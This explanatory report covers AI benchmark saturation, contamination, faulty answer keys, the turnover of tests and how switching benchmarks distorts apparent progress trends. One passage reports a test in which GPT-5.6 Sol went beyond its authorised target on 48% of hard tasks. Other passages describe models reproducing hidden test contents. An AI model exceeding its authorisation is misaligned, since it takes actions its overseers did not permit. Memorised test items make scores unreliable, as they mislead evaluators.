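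The same paper looked for traces of hidden tests in model outputs. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests, while the older Kimi K3 did so on one. In another probe, Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody in the style of Bach. It listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions contain none. Harmony textbooks also give such ranges, so this example alone proves little. The increase from one task to nine is harder to explain without exposure to the tests.

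Some models can reproduce most of a test set. After answering a HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next problems in the test with their reference solutions, and copied a spelling mistake. Across all runs it reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, compared with 9% and 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Marking every reproduced question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%. These adjusted scores are lower limits on the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the memorised problems anyway.

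An audit that finds no contamination is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean if it only rewords the questions. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, trained four models on the published wording of 100 test questions. Relative to questions left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing originals with paraphrases shows only the 6-point difference, so it misses about 76% of the effect, though the estimate is rough (50% to 113%). An audit can also be too small. With a few hundred questions, the rule they had set for claiming contamination detected a planted ten-point advantage only 5% to 11% of the time. GSM1k avoids the paraphrase problem because its questions are new, so a memorised answer doesn't help.

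### Practice with the test format

Models can also improve at a type of test without seeing any of its questions. Developers may add multiple-choice exercises to the training data or choose the data by its effect on benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) treats this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but shows that it distorts comparisons between models. The study tested 56 base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. Models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of compute.

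The researchers then gave every model the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this practice, the newer models led by only half a point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant. Older models gained the most, and some that had scored no better than random guessing improved by more than ten points.

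Another of their experiments suggests that the MMLU gap comes from the format and not from memorised questions. The usual way to score ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) is to check which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When the researchers instead listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, a gap about as large as the one on MMLU appeared on the same questions.

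The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 problems teach mathematics as well as format. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used a method that teaches much less. They trained each model on a single problem with a known answer, then let it practise on the test questions without the answer key, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, outscored the original by 27 points on average. After the original and the fine-tuned versions had all practised this way, the lead almost disappeared. On MATH-500, models did nearly as well on questions held back from the practice, so they had not just adapted to the questions they practised on. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill versions, which had learned from the outputs of a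 stronger model, kept an advantage, so some fine-tuning adds ability.

Format practice therefore makes a benchmark saturate sooner, because the score jumps to reflect an ability the model already partly had. Both studies used fairly small open models, so we can't infer from them how many points such practice adds to frontier models' scores.

### Wrong answers in the key

Errors in the answer key lower the score a model can reach by answering correctly, so models that know the subject equally well cluster below 100%. Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU are prone to such errors, and the faulty questions are difficult to find automatically.

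Hu and colleagues flagged questions for people to check where stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. Depending on which models they used, they flagged 27% to 32% of the MMLU questions they analysed, 4% to 8% of those from MATH and 48% to 58% of those from GPQA. They found faults in the content or scoring of some flagged questions, but the answer key is probably right for most of the flagged MMLU questions. Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, so the key could be wrong on only roughly 10% of the questions, unless the model had learned the same mistakes.

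### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks use automated tests instead of an answer key, and these tests can also be wrong. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove such faults. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, three engineers to a task, and kept 500. For its February 2026 statement, OpenAI re-examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

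In 49 of these tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One set of tests, for example, only accepts solutions with a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. In another 26, the tests were too broad. One description covers a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but the tests also check two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time. The other seven tasks had various faults.

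If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so this limit could have explained the slow progress of the previous six months. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task in Django, a web framework, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

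OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID. The tasks come from public code that many developers use for training, so developers can expose a model to them without intending to cheat. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Its statement gives examples but not the number of affected tasks, so it doesn't show how many points contamination added.

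Later scores suggest that the faulty tasks did not set a firm limit on scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Either the model guessed or remembered the unstated requirements, or the faults were less serious than OpenAI thought.

### Too few questions

A short test can fail to separate good models even if every question is sound. AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI researchers use as a benchmark, has only 30 questions a year, as Wang and Heckel note, so each is worth 3.3 points. If one model solves all 30 and another solves 27, the ten-point gap depends on three questions. When two equally good models differ on three questions, there is a one-in-four chance that the same model gets all three right.

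Gaps between models' scores are usually smaller near the ceiling, and the number of questions needed to detect a gap grows quickly as it shrinks. Detecting a one-point gap between two models near 95% takes about 3,650 questions by the ordinary formula, or half as many if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5. Even the smaller number is several times the number of questions in GPQA Diamond or SWE-bench Verified.

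### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar and colleagues looked for causes of saturation across 60 benchmarks. They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. They added two more from highly cited papers, then searched for further benchmarks of under-represented types, such as multilingual ones. The final 60 were 1 to 114 months old, and 23 researchers recorded their properties.

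On the saturation index explained earlier, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The researchers tested six hypotheses about what speeds it up:

| Expected to saturate faster | Number of benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests rather than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only rather than multilingual tests | 44 English, 16 multilingual | English tests more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
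| Synthetic or hybrid rather than human-written tests | Several categories | Expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages; fully synthetic ones also low, but recent |
| Closed-ended rather than open-ended answers | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests | All 60 | Slight rise with age; no significant link with popularity once age is included |
| Templated rather than free-form questions | 14 templated, 46 free-form | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

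In a combined statistical model, saturation was higher among older benchmarks and among those with fewer questions. Akhtar and colleagues describe both properties as strong predictors, but the evidence on age is modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The mean saturation index was 0.51 in the youngest group and 0.60 in the oldest, and the trend was not statistically significant. The combined model explains 88% of the variation in the index, but it uses at least nine properties to describe 60 benchmarks, so it could fit these data closely without predicting new cases well.

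The index partly builds in the effect of test size, because its formula includes the number of questions. With 10,000 questions instead of 198, the index in the earlier example would fall from 0.91 to 0.52, moving the benchmark from "very high" to "moderate". Larger tests do measure small gaps more precisely, but a correlation between test size and this index is not independent evidence of that.

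The result for private tests is weak because there were only four. Even if none of them had been saturated, that would happen by chance about 7% of the time, given that 48% of all benchmarks were saturated. The study therefore can't show that keeping questions secret makes no difference. The comparison of answer formats has larger groups of similar age, but the shares of saturated benchmarks would still have to differ by about 25 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

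Another limitation is that the hypotheses concern how fast benchmarks saturate, but the index describes each leaderboard at one moment. A test that saturated within a year and one that took five years can have the same index today. The selection of benchmarks may also hide part of the effect of age, if developers stop reporting benchmarks once they are saturated.

Forty of the benchmarks had documented problems such as contamination or wrong answers, and these were saturated more often than the rest. They were also about 20 months older on average. The faults may have sped up saturation, or researchers may have had more time to find faults in older tests. Data from a single point in time can't separate the two explanations.

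### Distinguishing mastery from lost resolution

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news when it means models have mastered the task. The best way to check is to write many new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the leading models score as high as before and still tie, mastery is the likely explanation, at least for questions of that difficulty. A fall in scores suggests familiarity with the old questions had helped. If the scores stay high but now differ between models, the old test had too few questions to show the difference.

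Reading the questions that the best models still get wrong also helps. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did this and showed that many failures came from flawed tests. If the tests had been sound, the same failures would have been evidence of a real weakness in the models. When new questions are too expensive to write, comparing scores across benchmarks can help. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* describes one such check, which looks for scores on one benchmark that are inflated after that benchmark's release.

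Even a sound score near 100% only shows mastery of what the grader checks. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, compares SWE-bench Verified's automated grader with the standard applied by maintainers, who review changes to real software projects before accepting them. Maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass the automated tests. METR warns that taking the scores at face value may lead people to overestimate how useful the agents are without human feedback or further work on the set-up.

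## Why do labs and researchers keep introducing new benchmarks?

AI developers have to replace some benchmarks because of saturation, but they change their tests more often than saturation alone requires. A new benchmark can also cover work that older tests left out, bring its creators citations or customers, help sell a model, or provide measurements for a safety policy.

Benchmark turnover is high. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 developer reports, so each report introduced an average of about three that no earlier report had used. They do not state how many recurred. At most 58 (31%) met their inclusion rules, which required at least five appearances. But the rules also excluded tests with images or sound, however often developers used them, so the share that recurs could be higher.

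### Harder questions and stricter scoring

A benchmark can run out of headroom before it is finished. AA-Robotics, which tests how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world, was still a research preview when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on it and two other models scored 78 and 75. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the company is already adding more difficult tasks. For CritPt, a physics test, it reports results on a hard subset of the questions, which lowers scores without requiring new questions.

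Stricter scoring has a similar effect. In AA-AnalystAgent, models answer questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average on single attempts must be between 62.5%, if it always fails the same questions, and about 91%, if it has the same chance on every question. Requiring five correct answers can therefore add up to 28 points of headroom. It also measures reliability, which matters to anyone who uses the answers.

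Developers also replace questions that models may have seen. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that models had already seen the older vulnerabilities, so it built a second version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the first version and 5.5% on the second. Prior exposure to the older vulnerabilities may explain part of these drops, but the recent ones could also be harder to exploit.

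### Work that older tests left out

Companies now often sell agents that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, and exam questions cover only a small part of what these agents do. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it highlighted tests modelled on professional work alongside academic ones, according to AI News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 to boost professional productivity and agentic work*. Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 for professional knowledge work* reports that one of these tests, GDPval, has tasks from 44 occupations. Nine months later, the tables for GPT-6 Astra included tests of operating a computer, searching the web, automating office work and transcribing printed string quartets.

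The third version of ARC-AGI also tests exploration, which the first two versions could not measure because they gave the test-taker all the information at the start. ARC Prize lists exploration as one of four abilities the third version measures, along with building a model of the surroundings, choosing goals and planning.

### Citations, customers and safety rules

Academic researchers earn citations when others adopt their benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues list 1,180 citations for the 2023 paper that introduced GPQA and 2,398 for the paper behind MATH-500. The paper on Humanity's Last Exam has hundreds of authors, which suggests that the people who wrote its questions shared the credit. These numbers don't measure how much citations and authorship motivate researchers.

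Companies that build products on AI models also make benchmarks. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, has a legal test named after it, and Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, made FrontierCode. Each reported score puts the company's name in front of possible customers. Both companies are also close to OpenAI. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) quotes Harvey's head of applied research praising the new model, and a Cognition executive praised GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's launch page. This did not visibly bias FrontierCode towards OpenAI, since GPT-6 Astra scored slightly below Claude Fable 5 on both parts of the test.

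Scale AI has a different commercial interest. It sells training data to AI developers, and it helped create Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. A hard public test can advertise the kind of expert-written tasks that such a company sells.

Benchmarks are also part of how developers market their models. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* remarks that, as with other launches, the company had "a new tranche of benchmarks". The tests tend to match the marketing message. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as a new standard for professional work, and most of the charts cover legal, scientific, design or office tasks. Two of the tests, GDPval v2 and LifeVal (everyday tasks), are OpenAI's own.

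Developers also need tests for their safety policies, which tie precautions to capability thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities, and others for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Once a model has clearly passed one threshold, the developer needs tests for the next.

Incidents can also prompt new tests. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI began testing whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. In tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Later models can't improve on Astra's result, so the test can now only show whether they do worse.

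### OpenAI's launch benchmarks from 2023 to 2026

The table below shows whether selected benchmarks appeared in each of five OpenAI launches. "Yes" means some version of the benchmark appeared in the launch material or, for GPT-6.2 Astra, in the launch charts.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
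| HellaSwag, GSM8K | yes | – | – | – | – |
| MMLU, HumanEval, DROP | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| MATH | – | yes | – | – | – |
| GPQA | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | – | yes | – | – |
| FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| GDPval | – | – | yes | – | version 2 |
| Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| FrontierCode | – | – | – | version 1.1 | version 2.0 |
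| Harvey LAB-AA, Vals Science Index | – | – | – | – | yes |

None of the 2023 tests in the table lasted until the end of 2025. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues analysed, only five appear in the September 2026 tables in any version: GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and Terminal-Bench. OpenAI reported record scores on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath when it announced GPT-5.2, according to The AI Report's *OpenAI Announces GPT-5.2 with Enhanced Math and Science Capabilities*. Less than a year later, neither benchmark appeared in the charts for GPT-6.2 Astra.

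OpenAI had good reasons to drop some of these tests. It had already stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tasks and contamination, and in September it described FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 as saturated. The case for dropping Humanity's Last Exam is less clear, because the exam still had plenty of headroom and GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on it, 57.2% to 65.0% with tools. Leaving it out made this weakness harder to see but did not completely hide it. OpenAI did chart the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score that includes the revised HLE-Diamond, on which GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Claude Fable 5.2.

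OpenAI's November results for GPT-6.2 Astra cover at least eleven tests, counting each combined index as one. Only six of them had appeared in any version in September, and at least two of those six had a new version number by November. One was the Artificial Analysis index, on which the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61 points under the old version and 57 under the new one.

### The rising cost of a hard test

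GPQA cost roughly $100,000 to make, which shocked many academics at the time. That is about $500 a question if spread over the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

Long agent tasks cost far more, particularly if the test needs a human baseline, a record of how long skilled people take. In 2026 a METR researcher, giving a personal view, estimated the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Two baselines per task would need more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than a million dollars. That is at least $20,000 a task, forty times the figure for a GPQA Diamond question, and it excludes the cost of writing the tasks. The estimate works out at over $300 an hour, presumably because it allows for scarce specialists and failed attempts.

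The hours of baseline work grow in proportion to task length. Finding people also gets harder, because fewer can complete a task that takes several days. Another researcher at METR said that the incomplete baselines for two of its existing task sets had already taken several researcher-years. More money can't remove the delay entirely, and models keep improving while researchers build the test.

According to a METR researcher, models seem to have partly saturated MirrorCode, a programming benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, while it was still in development. The researcher also said that its tasks turned out to be less representative of those already in METR's test suite. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task it believed would take a human engineer weeks. That figure is an estimate, not a measured baseline.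 Rebuilding a program is also unusual work because the original shows exactly what the result should do, which may have made the tasks easier for a model than their length suggests. MirrorCode is therefore good evidence that models can partly saturate a benchmark before it is finished, but weaker evidence that they can do weeks of ordinary engineering.

Higher costs also limit who can make benchmarks. A university group could afford GPQA, but a million-dollar test more often needs a large funder. AI developers are among the few organisations with both the money and an interest in the result. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath.

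### More coverage, fewer comparisons

A good reason to introduce new tests is that they can reveal differences between models that older tests barely show. In the September tables, all six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, the older science test, and GPT-6 Astra was only 1.4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research workflows, Astra scored 64.6% and Sol 22.4%.

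New questions can separate the best models again only if they are of the right difficulty. LiveBench is updated regularly, but the best models still nearly tied on it.

The main disadvantage of replacing benchmarks often is that few models have scores on the same tests. OpenAI's September tables have 40 rows and four columns for rival models from Anthropic and Google. Of these 160 cells, 89 are empty. Only seven rows have a score for every rival, and 13 have none. GPQA Diamond, the oldest test in the academic table, is the only one there with a complete row.

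Gaps like these make selective reporting possible. GPT-6 Astra beats every rival in four of the seven complete rows (57%), and every rival with a score in 17 of the 20 partly filled ones (85%). This is weak evidence of selection, because a row with fewer rivals is easier to win and a difference this large could arise by chance. Some gaps have ordinary causes. Several tests are internal, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused some questions on a health benchmark, so OpenAI used Claude Opus 5's answers for those questions. OpenAI also published unfavorable results, such as the one on Humanity's Last Exam.

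Even when both models have a score, the test conditions may differ. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model. If Fable scored around 60%, full marks on those nine tasks would have added about three points, so Astra would still lead. The cost comparison is less reliable, since OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum.

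New benchmarks do the most harm to comparisons over time, because developers seldom run old models on new tests. The only earlier OpenAI model in the September tables is GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who wants to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-4 has to link scores across several other benchmarks, and the result depends on the method used.

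## How does replacing the tests distort the apparent trend?

Changing benchmarks can make steady progress look like a slowdown, a jump or a decline, even when every score is correct. The trend also depends on which questions the test's creators keep, which results people publish and how much computing power they use for each answer. The October 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of several tests, changed so much that its old and new scores can't be plotted on the same chart.

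### Two tests of the same progress

Suppose that the capability of the best model rises by exactly one unit a year, and that scores follow the logistic curve

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%) and a is the slope, or how steeply the score rises around that point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model to place real AI models and benchmarks on one scale.

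In this example, both tests have a slope of 2. The old test has difficulty 0, and the new one, which researchers release in the third year, has difficulty 3.

| Year | Capability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 12% | – |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 3 | 1 | 88% | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 98% | 12% |
| 5 | 3 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | – | 88% |

Someone who follows only the old test sees two gains of 38 points, then one of 10 and one of less than 2, and may conclude that AI progress has stalled. On the new test alone, progress looks like it is accelerating, with a gain of 10 points followed by two of 38. Between years 4 and 5, the same improvement adds less than 2 points to the old test's score and 38 to the new one's. A chart that switches from the old test to the new one in year 4 shows a drop from 98% to 12%.

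Converting the scores to odds removes the bend, because the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of 7.4 every year on both tests. But this works only if the highest achievable score is known. If 3% of the answers in the old test's key are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 97%, and the scores for years 4 and 5 become 95.3% and 96.8%. The odds then grow by a factor of only 1.5 between those years, so the false slowdown returns.

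The slope, a, determines how long a test lasts. A model scores 10% when a(C − D) is −ln 9, or −2.197, and 90% when it is 2.197, so capability has to rise by 4.39 / a to take the score from 10% to 90%. If capability rises by one unit a year, that takes 4.4 years with a slope of 1, 2.2 years with a slope of 2 and 1.1 years with a slope of 4.

A test's scores rise steeply with capability when its questions are similar in difficulty, because a model that can solve one of them can soon solve most of the others. If three successive benchmarks had slopes of 1, 2 and 4, each would last half as long as the one before it, even with steady progress. This may partly explain why each version of ARC-AGI saturated sooner than the one before it. To rule this out, we would need to estimate each version's slope.

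### Keeping the questions that models failed

Creators of hard benchmarks often test candidate questions on current models and discard those the models answer correctly. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, this filtering pushes its score below its real level, and the score recovers when someone reruns the test.

In the extreme case, a model has a 30% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. It gets about 300 of 1,000 candidate questions right. The researchers discard those and keep the other 700, on which the model has so far scored 0%. When it tries the 700 questions again, it gets about 210 right. Its score has risen from 0% to 30% without any change to the model.

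Real models are more consistent than that. If the model knew the same 300 answers on every run, its second score would still be 0%. An intermediate model might have a 60% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of the test and no chance on the rest. It would also start at 30%, then score about 17% on the second try after filtering. The creators could nearly remove the effect by keeping only questions that this model fails five times in a row, which would bring its next score below 1%.

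Filtering also affects comparisons between models. Two equally good models might each know a random half of the questions. If the creators keep only the questions the first model gets wrong, the first scores 0% and the second about 50%. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so the difference is smaller. Still, the first new model to take a filtered benchmark is likely to look like a bigger step forward than it is.

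Phan, Gatti and colleagues filtered Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by rejecting questions that leading models could answer, so the low scores at launch were partly by design. Models still scored above zero on the remaining questions. The researchers attribute this to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. That warning applies only to the first few percentage points. The launch scores, all below 10%, came from new runs on the filtered questions, so they already include any gain from rerunning the models, and that gain can't explain the later rise to 61.4%.

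Removing flawed or easy questions later also changes the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% on the full exam and 68% on the revised HLE-Diamond. For the physics test CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis (2026) instead made the test harder by leaving out 30 of the 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 45%. If both can solve the 30 discarded questions, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set, and the selection would have widened the gap between them from 15 points to 27.

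### Results that never appear

Selective reporting can create a false trend even when every score is accurate. Suppose a developer runs a new model and its predecessor on 12 tests. The two are equally capable, but luck makes the difference between them vary from test to test, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average difference is close to zero over all 12 tests, but about 3 points over the four tests with the largest gains. If the developer reports only the best four at each of five successive launches, the published gains add up to about 15 points, even though the models have not improved.

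Frequently replacing tests makes this hard to notice. If the developer kept the same four tests for the next launch, much of the lucky gain would disappear in the new model's scores. When the developer chooses new tests instead, it never publishes that correction.

People who draw charts make similar choices. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, follows the best scores on seven benchmarks, among them FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and HLE, and concludes that problems meant to last for years are being solved in months. It leaves out TaxEval, the tax test on which scores have barely risen. But the chart also understates progress. It is dated 10 November 2026 and gives 27% for HLE and 83% for SWE-bench Verified, though by then Artificial Analysis had measured 61.4% on HLE and Vals AI had measured 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

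### Higher scores at a higher price

Scores also rise when developers change the harness or spend more on each answer. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score varies by 36 points depending on the harness. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at its lowest effort setting, which costs $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, which costs $10.04.

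When a model has several scores, charts of the best models usually plot the highest. The progress charts on Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page, for example, show each model's highest-scoring effort setting. A developer can therefore raise the line by offering a more expensive setting of an existing model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models, and that scores may misrepresent capability per dollar.

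Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reaches a related result from 21,024 posted prices for AI services. The price of a given quality of model fell by about half each year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

The highest setting is right for measuring what AI can do at all, which is often what people want to know about dangerous capabilities. Measuring the trend in what ordinary users get requires a fixed budget. The two measures can differ a lot at the top of the index, where GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58, but GPT-6.1 Sol costs about an eighth as much per task.

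### Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index

The Intelligence Index had already changed scale once in 2026. In January, version 4 replaced three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, and the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. On a plot of the raw scores, the best AI models would appear to have lost almost a third of their ability.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on 4 September, it explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, but that the frontier was now moving too fast to wait. It removed GPQA Diamond as saturated and added two tests of professional work, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Artificial Analysis then brought in a new version of Terminal-Bench and a test of business workflows, AutomationBench-AA, with version 4.3. Version 5 followed on 27 October:

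| Change in version 5 | Tests, with their weight in the index |
|---|---|
| New | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) |
| Revised | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%), CritPt v2 hard subset (10%) |
| Kept | AA-Briefcase (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) |
| Removed | GDPval-AA v2.1, SciCode, AA-LCR v1.1 |

New and revised tests make up 65% of the index's weight. The four tests that stayed were added in September or later, so none of the nine was in the index in its present form in August. The index's entire content changed in under eight weeks, while its name and its scale of 0 to 100 stayed the same.

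Tests with private questions or answers now carry 60% of the weight, compared with 40% in version 4.2 and 20% before that. This makes it harder for developers to train on the questions. It also prevents outsiders from running the index on other models themselves.

The scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, dropped sharply. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page gave that model 55 points on version 4.3.2, fourth among 215 models. On version 5 it has 46. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap understates the difference because it counts Kimi as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights on the day of the announcement. The best models already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5.

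IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, points out that the open models had not suddenly become worse. It attributes the wider gap to the new tests removing points that models had gained through optimisation for public questions. The results on individual tests give this explanation only limited support. The table below breaks down the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by test, multiplying each score difference by the test's weight. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from IT之家, and the information on which tests are private comes from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

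| Test | Private? | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Part of the gap (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | no | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | no | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | yes | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| The other five tests | three of five | – | – | about 0.5 |

Almost all of the gap comes from four tests that were new or revised in version 5, and the two models score about the same on the other half of the index. But of those four tests, the two public ones account for more of the gap than the two private ones. If Kimi's earlier scores had depended mainly on public questions, we would expect the private tests to account for more.

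AA-Omniscience, which tests what models know and how often they make up answers, offers a more direct check. Artificial Analysis revised it by removing the questions it had published and those that had become too easy, then adding new ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average but by 0.6 points for the median model, so a few models must have lost considerably more than the rest. Most models' scores did not depend much on the old questions.

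Kimi's best result fits the contamination explanation. Kimi leads all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found it mentioning hidden grading rules on that public test. Contamination probably explains some of the change in the gap. The rest may be because open-weight models are weaker at the scientific and coding work that version 5 emphasises. Artificial Analysis changed the questions, the weights and the share of private tests at the same time, so the totals can't show how much each change contributed.

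Most older models have no version 5 score. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, copies index scores into his online gallery of 110 models. Raschka (2026) reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that 87 of them had a page at Artificial Analysis on 2 November, but only 15 had a version 5 total. Globaia had used the index for a chart of the race between AI companies since 2023, but had to switch to the Epoch Capabilities Index because version 5 covered only the newest models.

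Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, for this purpose on the same day. It puts models released since November 2022 on one fitted scale, and the company now uses it for its charts of progress over time.

### Comparisons that survive the change

Two models with version 5 scores can be compared if the effort settings are stated, but the differences at the very top are too small to mean much. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one point. The ordinary formula gives a total score a standard error of up to 1.5 points, counting only sampling error on the eight tests other than AA-Briefcase. Several of the tests are short, with 40 tasks in the CritPt subset and 66 in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

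Results on an unchanged test also remain comparable from one version of the index to the next. For instance, the best score on GDP.pdf was 33.2% at the start of September and 33% at the end of October, showing no visible progress while the index around it changed completely. Such comparisons cover only a few weeks because the tests are new. AA-Briefcase results need more care because they are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs. Raschka notes that the published rating can change later, while the index keeps using a frozen value.

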